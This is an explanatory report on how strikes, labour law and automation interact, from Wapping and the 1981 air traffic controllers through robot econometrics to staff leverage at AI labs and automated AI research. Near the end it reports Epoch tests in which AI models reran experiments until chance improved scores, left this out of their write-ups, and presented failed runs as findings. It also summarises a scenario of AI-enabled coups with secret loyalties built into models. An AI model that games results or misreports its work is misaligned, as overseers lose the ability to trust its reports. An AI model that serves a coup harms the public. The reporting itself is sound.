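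The dismissal rule made the strike cheaper for the company but did little to keep the papers going. Leighton estimated that the company had saved between £40 million and £60 million in redundancy pay. By September 1986, however, it was offering £60 million in compensation, or about £11,000 for each person dismissed, so the saving would have largely disappeared if everyone had accepted. The company had more to gain from the timing, because it got rid of its old workforce in one night and the strikers had to bargain for money that the law would otherwise have given them.

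Once the company could print its papers, its remaining weak point was distribution, which the restrictions on secondary action and the policing protected. The police spent over 1,280,000 hours on the dispute, according to Hansard (1988), equivalent to more than 400 officers working an eight-hour shift every day for a year. The policing cost the police about £5.75 million extra, and News International paid none of it. Documents in the Special Branch Files Project's *Special Branch Kept Close Watch of the Industrial Dispute* show that Special Branch, the police's political intelligence unit, also watched the strikers closely.

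### The American air traffic controllers, 1981

The United States government had already shown that an employer could replace thousands of scarce specialists without new machines. On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. A new controller took about three years to qualify fully, and the union believed that the airlines could not fly without its members. But federal law banned strikes by government employees. President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed the 11,345 who did not.

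The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed them, had been preparing since the previous year. It ordered airlines to cut their peak flights at the 22 busiest airports by about half, and it kept planes on the ground until controllers had room for them in the air. Supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and several hundred military controllers handled the remaining flights. Airline pilots kept flying, and within days about three-quarters of scheduled flights were running.

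The victory was expensive. The airlines lost roughly $30 million a day at first, and estimates of the full cost, including training replacements, run to billions of dollars. The government had estimated that the union's opening demands would cost about $770 million. The FAA restricted traffic at some airports into 1983. It had expected to rebuild its workforce in about two years, but staffing took closer to ten to recover. In 1982 the FAA announced a plan to automate more of the controllers' work, but it abandoned much of the main project in 1994 after long delays and large cost overruns.

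## Statistical studies of labour conflict and automation

Famous cases such as McCormick's and Wapping can mislead. Historians have written a great deal about the McCormick foundry because its owner bought machines after a strike, and they have had less reason to write about foundries where the owner bought none. Some economists have instead counted strikes, patents and robots across whole industries and countries. Several found more invention, or more robots, where workers had struck or had strong bargaining rights, but others found no link or the opposite.

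### Strikes and patents in England, 1790-1849

Aurich and Dittmar counted strike reports in *The Times* for each of 21 English industries in every year from 1790 to 1849, and compared them with the number of patents in the same industry and year. A large industry could have more strikes and more patents without either causing the other, and both could rise as the economy grew. Aurich and Dittmar therefore compared each industry with itself in other years, after adjusting for changes that affected all industries at once. In a stricter version, they compared only years within the same decade.

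Each additional strike report in a year was associated with 2.3 per cent more patents in textiles and 1.2 per cent more in other industries. In the stricter version of the analysis, the effect outside textiles was too small to distinguish from zero.

The textile result comes mostly from the years after Parliament legalised unions in 1824. The extra effect of each report in textiles after that date is 7.6 per cent in the paper's introduction, but 5 to 6 per cent in its main table. Adding up all the terms in the table gives a total effect of about 4 per cent per report. At that rate, ten more reports in a year would be associated with nearly 50 per cent more textile patents.

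Business conditions and wages, rather than strikes, could explain this result. Workers tended to strike when business was good, and good business also gives inventors more customers. Aurich and Dittmar therefore added data on output in seven industries and on wages in the four with usable records. The textile result barely changed. Past wages also predicted patents, so strikes seem to have added to ordinary cost pressure rather than replaced it. They also checked whether new inventions were provoking the strikes, and found no sign that strikes rose in the year after a rise in patents.

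An inventor could respond to a strike within a year because textile machines needed little scientific knowledge. Roberts built his first self-acting mule in four months. Strikes were most strongly linked to patents of above-average quality, judged by how often later writers referred to them. But strikes did not predict the top 5 per cent of patents, which may have taken longer to develop and probably include the inventions that historians know best.

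Aurich and Dittmar also matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs. Workers in 13 of these jobs had organised before 1824. After 1824, patents for the other 25 jobs grew faster, especially in years with many strikes. They conclude that inventors were helping employers shift production towards people who were less able to strike.

Wages in cotton mills fit this interpretation. Pay for jobs that had been above the median before 1824 fell by more than 25 per cent relative to the rest. Jobs that appear in the records only after 1824 paid around 10 shillings a week, about half as much as the older ones. But few patents show whether an invention saved labour, so a patent for a non-union job could have created or removed work for unorganised people. No records survive of how many people held each job.

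The evidence on legalisation depends on one industry and one change in the law, so anything else that changed in textiles in the mid-1820s could have contributed. The authors reply that legalisation was close to an accident. A few members of Parliament pushed it through almost unnoticed, and the prime minister later said he would have opposed the bill had he known what it contained. Parliament is therefore unlikely to have been responding to events in the mills, but this does not rule out some other change at the same time.

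The results outside textiles are also hard to explain. The new law applied to workers in every industry, yet outside textiles the increase in patents associated with each strike report fell from 2.6 per cent before 1824 to 0.6 per cent afterwards. The old ban had weighed most heavily on textile workers, which may explain why the link between strikes and patents grew stronger in textiles, but not why it weakened elsewhere.

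### Electricity and strikes in Sweden, 1900-1920

New technology can also lead to strikes. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) studies this using the layout of Sweden's early power network. The state built large hydroelectric stations at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, choosing the sites mainly for their waterfalls and their place in a planned national grid, and then connected them. Parishes that happened to lie between the two stations got reliable electricity early, regardless of their local industry or labour relations.

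The authors compared 192 of these parishes with the rest of the country, 2,470 parishes in all. In 1900 the two groups had workforces of similar size and no significant difference in the number of strikes. After the line arrived, strikes in the connected parishes rose by about 11 per cent and strikers by about 42 per cent. These percentages are approximate because most parishes had no strikes, so the authors added one to every count before taking logarithms. The chance that a parish had any strike rose by about 8 percentage points.

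Most of the additional strikes were for higher wages. Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by only about 3 per cent. The national record from 1891 to 1920 includes just two identified strikes that openly aimed to block new machinery.

Strikes rose in industry and services, but only in parishes that already had more manufacturing than most. They did not rise significantly in farming, even though electric motors threatened farm labourers most, since a motor could thresh, clean and crush grain. The workforce in connected parishes grew by about 11 per cent, and the share of medium-skilled jobs rose. Employers there needed more workers and had fewer outsiders to replace strikers with. They had also bought machinery that would stand idle during a strike.

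The Swedish workers who had most to lose from electricity seldom struck, while those whose position had improved struck for more pay. This does not fit the simple account in which workers strike to stop machines that threaten them. Molinder and colleagues point out that workers whose jobs are disappearing have reason to protest but little chance of winning. The rarity of strikes against machines is therefore poor evidence that workers welcomed the machines.

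The study provides less evidence about individual employers, because its data cover which parishes had a power line but not which firms had bought motors. It also could not distinguish strikes for gains from defensive strikes with much confidence once the results were divided by sector.

### Well-paid jobs in the United States, 1980-2016

Electric motors mostly created more work for people in Swedish factories, but American automation since 1980 has more often eliminated jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that it has eliminated the better-paid jobs first. They study "rents", the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules, or employers paying extra so that staff work harder.

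Suppose a union contract pays $30 an hour for a job, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine. But the economy loses $5 an hour, because it spends $25 to free labour that is worth only $20 elsewhere. If the job had paid $20, the firm would not have bought the machine.

This loss depends on the wage staying at $30. If the worker could agree to take $24, both sides would do better than with the machine. In the workshop owner's bargaining example, the threat of a machine lowers wages in this way, and the owner never runs the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that wages do not adjust enough, and their evidence suggests that wages often haven't.

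Within groups of similar American workers, those between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay lost the most from automation. The lowest-paid workers in each group had no rent to lose, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, and some of the best-paid had jobs that machines could not do. The authors also used other signs of a rent, such as how rarely people quit a job and how much pay they lost when laid off. They estimate that automated jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could get elsewhere. The loss of this rent explains about a fifth of the relative fall in wages among the groups most exposed to automation, and it cancelled between 60 and 90 per cent of the productivity gain.

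Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count high pay as a rent if a worker's specialised skill would earn it from another employer. For a skilled trade, their argument therefore covers only what union rules or similar protections add to the wage. But a firm has a reason to automate expensive work whatever made it expensive. A study led by the economist David Hémous found that higher labour costs led firms to patent more automation technology, according to AlphaGalileo's summary, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*. The study used patents for machine tools, textile machinery and paper machines, and economic data from 41 countries.

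### The hold-up argument

Strong unions could also encourage automation through hold-up, in which workers demand a larger share once the employer cannot get its money back. Presidente (2022) models this in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*. The model depends on the firm buying its equipment before it hires workers and bargains over their pay.

Suppose the equipment costs 60 and, with workers to run it, produces goods worth 100. If the workers refuse to work, the firm gets only the equipment's resale value. For simplicity, suppose also that the workers would earn nothing elsewhere and that each side gets half the gain from reaching an agreement.

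| Resale value of the equipment | Gain from agreeing | Wages | Profit after paying for the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 70 | 35 | 5 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | -10 |

The equipment costs the same and makes the same goods in every row. The workers get more in the lower rows because the firm would lose more if they walked out. In the last row, the firm would have been better off not investing.

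Suppose the firm could instead spend 90 on robots that make the same goods without workers, for a profit of 10. If it could resell the ordinary equipment for 60, it would choose the workers and make 20. If it could resell it for only 30, it would choose the robots, even though they cost 50% more.

Both sides could do better if the workers could promise in advance not to use their advantage. In the last row, a binding promise to accept 25 would leave the firm a profit of 15, more than it would make with robots, and the workers would keep their jobs. If the promise can't be enforced, the firm has to expect them to ask for 50 after it buys the equipment. The Pacific dockworkers sold employers something close to such a promise in 1960, backed by financial penalties.

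Presidente predicts from the model that firms will buy more robots, and less of the equipment that needs people to run it, where workers have strong bargaining rights. Both effects should be larger in industries where firms cannot easily resell what they buy.

### Industrial robots, 1993-2015

To test this, Presidente used annual shipments of industrial robots to 18 industries in the richer countries of the OECD. Presidente measured how hard each industry's equipment is to resell by how much second-hand equipment American firms in that industry bought in 1994. If they bought little, their machines probably had few other uses. Car and chemical manufacturers bought the least, and construction firms, which use general-purpose machinery, bought the most. Presidente left the United States out of the main comparison so that American robot purchases could not affect the result.

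The test is whether the gap in robot purchases between industries such as car making and construction is wider in countries where labour has stronger rights. It compares industries within the same country and year, after allowing for what is normal in each industry worldwide. German car makers might buy many robots because Germany is rich or because cars suit robots, and neither would count as support.

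It was wider on three of the four measures of labour's strength. In industries where equipment was unusually hard to resell, having all of the labour rights measured rather than none was associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.4 robots a year per thousand workers. The average shipment was about 0.5, so the effect is large, but two of the three results were only weakly significant. The fourth measure, the share of workers who belong to a union, showed no effect. Membership may be a poor guide to bargaining power in much of Europe, where union agreements also cover many non-members. Still, an effect there would have strengthened the case for the hold-up argument.

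Investment in all kinds of equipment showed the opposite pattern, as the model predicts. In the same industries, it was about a quarter lower where the constitution protected the rights to organise, bargain and strike. Presidente did not find this result either when using union membership or the coverage of union agreements instead.

In a separate test, Presidente examined whether industries that had more strikes in the early 1990s increased their robot purchases faster as robots became cheaper after 1995. There were few direct figures on robot prices, so Presidente used the American price of semiconductors instead. Each 10 per cent fall in that price was associated with about 23 additional robots a year in industries where an unusually large number of workers had struck. Results were similar when strikes were measured by their number or by total days lost, but not by days lost per worker.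 The industries were also very broad, with all of manufacturing counted as one.

Presidente warns that this does not prove that bargaining rights caused firms to buy robots, and cites research that points to a different explanation. Belloc and colleagues found more automation where employees had stronger representation at work, especially where they cooperated with managers. A union that helps introduce a machine can make it more profitable, as the American typographical union did when it trained its members on the Linotype.

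Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) found that firms in 19 Western countries adopted fewer robots between 2006 and 2016 where the law made it harder to dismiss workers. This is the opposite of Presidente's main result, which concerned a different kind of labour law. Both findings can be right, because a right to strike makes it more expensive to depend on workers, whereas protection against dismissal makes it more expensive to replace them. Murdoch, for example, had a much stronger reason to replace his printers because he could dismiss them during a strike without redundancy pay. Studies that combine both kinds of law in one measure of "labour-friendly" policy could find either effect or none.

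Unions can also affect who loses out after a firm buys a machine. Presidente cites a German study by Dauth and colleagues in which robots displaced fewer workers in areas with more union members, and admits that this is hard to reconcile with the hold-up argument. Boustan and colleagues found similar protection for union members when computerised machine tools spread in the United States. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* reports a recent finding that union members are better protected against potential threats from AI. Strong unions could plausibly both attract automation and protect their current members from it, as the New York printers' union did in 1974 when it gave employers the right to automate in exchange for lifetime jobs.

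### Robots and union membership

Robots may also weaken unions even where employers did not buy them for that purpose. Balcázar's *Unions and robots* (2022) found that robot adoption reduced union membership in the United States between 2004 and 2014. The proposed explanation, almost the reverse of deskilling, is that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more when they spend time on union activity. In later work, Balcázar put the fall at 0.07 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers a year. American union membership has fallen by about 0.3 points a year on average since the mid-1960s, so the estimated effect is a meaningful part of the decline but leaves much of it to other causes.

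*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) uses new figures on union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Membership fell more in regions that were more exposed to robots, mostly because jobs moved from industries with many union members to industries with few. The paper found no clear evidence of a systematic fall in membership within the industries that used more robots.

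The European pattern looks closer to that of the container ports, where the union kept control of the remaining dock work while much of the other work moved inland to people it did not represent. If employers had mainly used robots to drive unions out of their own factories, membership should have fallen inside those industries too. Some employers may have done this without changing the average.

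### Employers' motives

Data on strikes and robot purchases alone don't show why employers automated. After a strike, one factory owner might buy robots to cut the wage bill, another because late deliveries had lost customers, and a third to get rid of the union. Controlling for wages helps only a little, because a strike also gives an owner reason to think wages may rise later. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms would automate union jobs first even if their owners had no opinion about unions.

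Patents are even weaker evidence of employers' intentions, because the inventor is often someone else. After 1824, independent machine makers took out a growing share of English textile patents. A machine maker who read about a strike in *The Times* could see a chance to sell machines, whatever the mill owners wanted them for. Patent counts also do not measure how many employers bought the machines. Few mill owners bought Roberts's mule at first, for example.

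Studies of robot shipments miss firms that win lower wages by threatening to buy robots but never order any. Arnoud's research on wages is better suited to finding such threats, but it cannot identify the employers who made them.

McCormick's would appear in a dataset like these as a strike followed by a purchase of machinery. It would count as evidence that strikes lead to automation, even though the machines worked badly and the company had other ways to defeat the moulders. The stove foundries would count as evidence against this, because they had a strong union and kept moulding by hand. But their owners had fought the union for years and had no machine to buy.

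## How AI lab staff have used their leverage, 2018 to December 2026

Staff at AI companies have mostly signed letters, resigned or threatened to resign, and have rarely stopped work together. Their two clearest victories came in 2018, when Google gave up a military contract, and in 2023, when OpenAI reinstated its chief executive. Google has since refused most of its staff's demands on military work, and some of its staff are now trying to win union recognition in London.

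### Project Maven, 2018

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

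Google had told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although some managers hoped it would lead to much larger ones. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The Pentagon carried on with Maven after Google left, and the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

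### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire all of them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

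In the terms of the bargaining example, the staff had a fallback almost as good as their existing jobs, while the board's fallback was to keep a company with almost no employees. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money.

Altman and the main investors wanted the same outcome as the staff, so the episode shows that staff who are hard to replace can defeat a board with little other support. It is much weaker evidence that they could defeat managers and investors together.

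### The 2024 dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees who opposed it held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 people and said all of them had taken part in the disruption. The organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

Google kept the contract. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that its terms barred the two companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google would have had to break the contract to meet the protesters' demands, and it could easily spare fifty people.

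### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, which makes Claude, to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed letters asking their companies to keep similar limits. If every leading lab had refused, the Pentagon would have had no equally good supplier.

In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements, according to Nolan. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Google's managers could see from this that they might lose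 more than one contract if they refused.

Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other companies. It also said that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the agreement lacked safeguards against both. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner spent months urging stronger restrictions and then resigned.

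In July about a thousand employees of AI companies petitioned for regulation of the industry. Regulation would avoid one weakness of the earlier letters, because a company that complied would not lose work to a less scrupulous competitor. The stove moulders' union reasoned the same way when it tried to impose similar labour costs on every manufacturer. But the moulders could stop production at a foundry that refused, and a government does not depend on AI researchers' labour in the same way.

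### One resignation and the lifetime gag

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She told Breese that posts there containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking the company's rules on aggressive language.

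A Google DeepMind engineer stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon agreement, using a combination of sick leave and holiday (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She formally resigned on 20 October.

Her contract barred her for life from disparaging Google. She spoke publicly anyway, and other researchers protested that the clause could silence warnings about AI's dangers. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google also promised easier terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). OpenAI had similarly backed down in 2024, after reporters revealed that people who left without signing such a clause could lose their shares.

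This was a real gain for the staff, but Google gave up little by granting it. The Pentagon agreement stayed in place, and suing a former engineer for criticising military work would have brought the company more of the publicity it wanted to avoid.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind staff began campaigning for a union after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. An early account, The JC's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel*, also mentions that staff were uneasy about reports that Israel's defence ministry was using Google's technology. The employees organised through the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers, and Unite, a large general union.

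In a vote held only among CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent backed asking Google for recognition, which would commit the company to bargaining with the two unions. The CWU dates the vote to May 2026, while *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) puts it in April. The union announced the percentage without the number of votes. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize".

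The staff wanted Google to:

- stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI;
- restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- create an independent ethics body;
- let individuals refuse to work on a project on moral grounds.

Their letter of early May gave Google ten working days to respond. On 19 May the company refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). This delayed any legal attempt to force recognition. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) says the two sides had 20 working days for talks and could extend this period.

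The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield of the CWU said managers had left the matter to human-resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not, had "acted in good faith from the outset", and would keep taking part constructively. Both statements come from a WIRED article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

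The organisers expected a ballot within months. It was still to come on 1 December, when Steinhorn published *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

Sources differ on how many people the union would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and treats that as the size of the whole London office. If the two sides cannot agree on which jobs to include, the committee decides.

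A recent change in the law makes the ballot easier to win. Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40 per cent of everyone it would represent. In an office of 1,200, that meant 480 votes in favour. A simple majority of those voting is now enough, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), so if only 600 people voted, 301 votes could win. The organisers hope that more than half the office will take part.

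Applications can still be slow and unsuccessful. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee rejected the application more than a year later in its *Recognition Decision* (2026).

Google has meanwhile let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, where more than 7,000 people work. Prospect hopes to bargain over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Google had little reason to refuse, because a law that took effect three days before the deal gave unions a right of access, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep denying it.

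### What recognition would and would not give them

DeepMind's managers argue that a recognised union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company takes. British law supports them, because it obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays when the committee orders recognition. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining on exactly those subjects. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal means of making Google discuss its Pentagon contracts.

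They could raise it anyway, and a union could organise a strike. But British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, working conditions or who does which work. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects might qualify, but a demand that Google cancel a contract with a foreign government probably would not. If the strike were lawful, Google could not dismiss the strikers as News International did in 1986, because such dismissals are now automatically unfair.

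The campaigners have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but do nothing likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. The existing models would keep running, so Google's customers might notice nothing for months, whereas a newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales for good. The damage to Google would come later, if OpenAI or Anthropic pulled ahead. Google DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, so researchers at other offices could take over some of the work unless they joined the strike.

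Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant maintenance and the labs "cannot afford strikes", but added that staff were not close to holding one. Two anonymous union supporters at DeepMind said the company struggles to replace researchers and has not laid anyone off for years. They want to organise now, before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

Other employees are less confident. Current and former Google staff told Nolan that they had lost leverage since 2018 because of layoffs across the technology industry and pressure to cut costs. Layoffs at other companies may matter less to a specialist in training large models than to most of Google's engineers, but a company-wide protest needs those engineers too.

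The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign in Britain. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising, partly because they worried about who would control the company.

### Why some protests worked

| Dispute | Who took part | What conceding would have cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% of employees signed | A small contract and the hope of larger ones | Google did not renew |
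| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Over 90% threatened to leave | The board's authority, but little commercially | OpenAI reinstated Altman |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Small groups held sit-ins | A breach of a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon | Google dismissed about 50 people |
| Pentagon agreement, 2026 | About 0.3% of employees signed | Military work and possible retaliation | Google signed |
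| Lifetime gag, 2026 | One public resignation, then a staff protest | Very little | Google stopped enforcing it against leavers |

The number of staff who took part was only loosely related to the outcome. One engineer's resignation started the retreat over the gag clause, but 600 signatures did not stop the Pentagon agreement. The table's percentages for Google are shares of its whole workforce, which has more than doubled since 2018 to about 190,000. Far fewer people work on Gemini, and if many of the 600 signers were among them, the protest had more support than the table suggests among the staff who mattered most.

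The ability to leave mattered most when people could leave together. Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's staff could have moved in a week and carried on with much the same work. A DeepMind researcher can probably find another job too, but most of the obvious employers have signed agreements like the one the researcher objects to. Leaving one at a time also weakens the campaign inside the company. The union effort lost one of its participants when Liguori resigned.

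Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though competitors were willing to do military work. Their willingness explains why the Pentagon could continue the programme better than it explains Google's decision. Competitors' willingness probably influenced Google more by 2026. Military customers then wanted the same general models that Google sold to everyone else, its main competitors had agreed to supply the military, and the Pentagon had punished the one laboratory that refused.

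The record best fits the explanation that staff win when their employer loses little by conceding. OpenAI's staff asked for something that investors wanted anyway, and the gag clause was worth little to Google. Maven is the main exception, since managers gave up business they wanted, though the contract was still small. However, this short list covers only public disputes and leaves out any project that managers quietly dropped because they expected trouble. Staff can also make it harder for managers to refuse. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and had always come from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

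The Maven pledge lasted less than seven years because it was only company policy, which Google could change alone. The Pacific dockworkers and their employers put their 1960 bargain into a contract with financial penalties. A union agreement at DeepMind might not be as strong, because British courts treat collective agreements as legally binding only if the text says so. Google would find it harder to withdraw a right to refuse military work if that right were also in each employee's contract.

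## What automated AI research could do to staff leverage

Much of the work that makes AI researchers hard to replace now goes into automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers and engineers. By late 2026 these systems had made their users considerably faster, but they could not yet be trusted with a whole research project. The staff's leverage depends on how long their employers need them.

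### Scarce now, replaceable later

The essayist Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that there are so few top AI researchers that companies must negotiate with them. Their position is much like that of Marshall's plasterers. A lab has no good substitute for them, and it spends more on computing than on pay, so it can afford to pay a small group very well.

In May, the journalist Garrison Lovely had taken a gloomier view in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. He agreed that researchers are irreplaceable for now, and that this lets some of them command billion-dollar pay packages. But he told them they spend their days "frantically trying to render" themselves obsolete. If they succeed, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. Lovely did not expect this to happen in 2026, but he advised researchers to think about how to use their leverage while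 they had it.

Both men can be right, because an AI system that assists researchers affects their bargaining position differently from one that replaces them. The invented figures below extend the workshop example. As before, the staff could earn 20 elsewhere, and the two sides split equally any gain from reaching a deal.

| Stage | Output of staff and AI together | Output of AI alone | Gain from agreeing | Staff pay |
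|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| AI assists the staff | 200 | 40 | 140 | 90 |
| AI does most of the work | 400 | 300 | 80 | 60 |
| AI needs almost no help | 500 | 480 | 0 | 20 |

Pay depends on how much more the lab can produce with its staff than without them. A good AI assistant widens that difference at first, so pay rises. Later the AI can do so much alone that the difference shrinks and pay falls, even though total output is still growing. Record salaries in 2026 are consistent with Lovely's warning, since a lab might pay the most shortly before its staff lose their leverage.

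Staff leverage may already be declining in the wider technology industry. In its summary of *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, Jacobin says that tech workers have recently lost much of their power, especially because of AI. Most of these workers are easier to replace than the researchers Alexander had in mind.

The last row also matters to people outside the labs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, observes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need them, and strikes might fail because AI could do the strikers' work.

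In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The finished system will obey unethical orders as long as they are legal, which could include orders to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI.

The scenario would require AI far more advanced than any that existed in 2025, and the paper predicts that people will push for systems that obey both the law and their leaders. But the engineers in the scenario still work for the company when they lose an argument over how to design the systems that will replace them.

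### How far AI has replaced researchers

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The speed estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

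Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic. It reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If METR is right that progress has only doubled, writing code was probably not the main constraint. Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

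The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at zero. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but harder to define. As a precedent, he cites software companies, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

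AI has come closest to replacing researchers on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained a model for about half an hour with each one, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard.

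The human competitors were 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do it. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

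The contest favoured the agents in several ways. They could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed. The scoring heavily penalised untested ideas, because a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. People had also chosen the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people decide how to measure a fault, agents search for promising fixes, and people refine them.

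Agents did much worse when they had to carry out a whole project. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement, after an adjustment for how much GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out.

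Epoch also tested models on its staff's ordinary work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements an employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with limits so tight that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer versions of both models, but none of the six models tested met its standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch has handed over one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets them right the first time.

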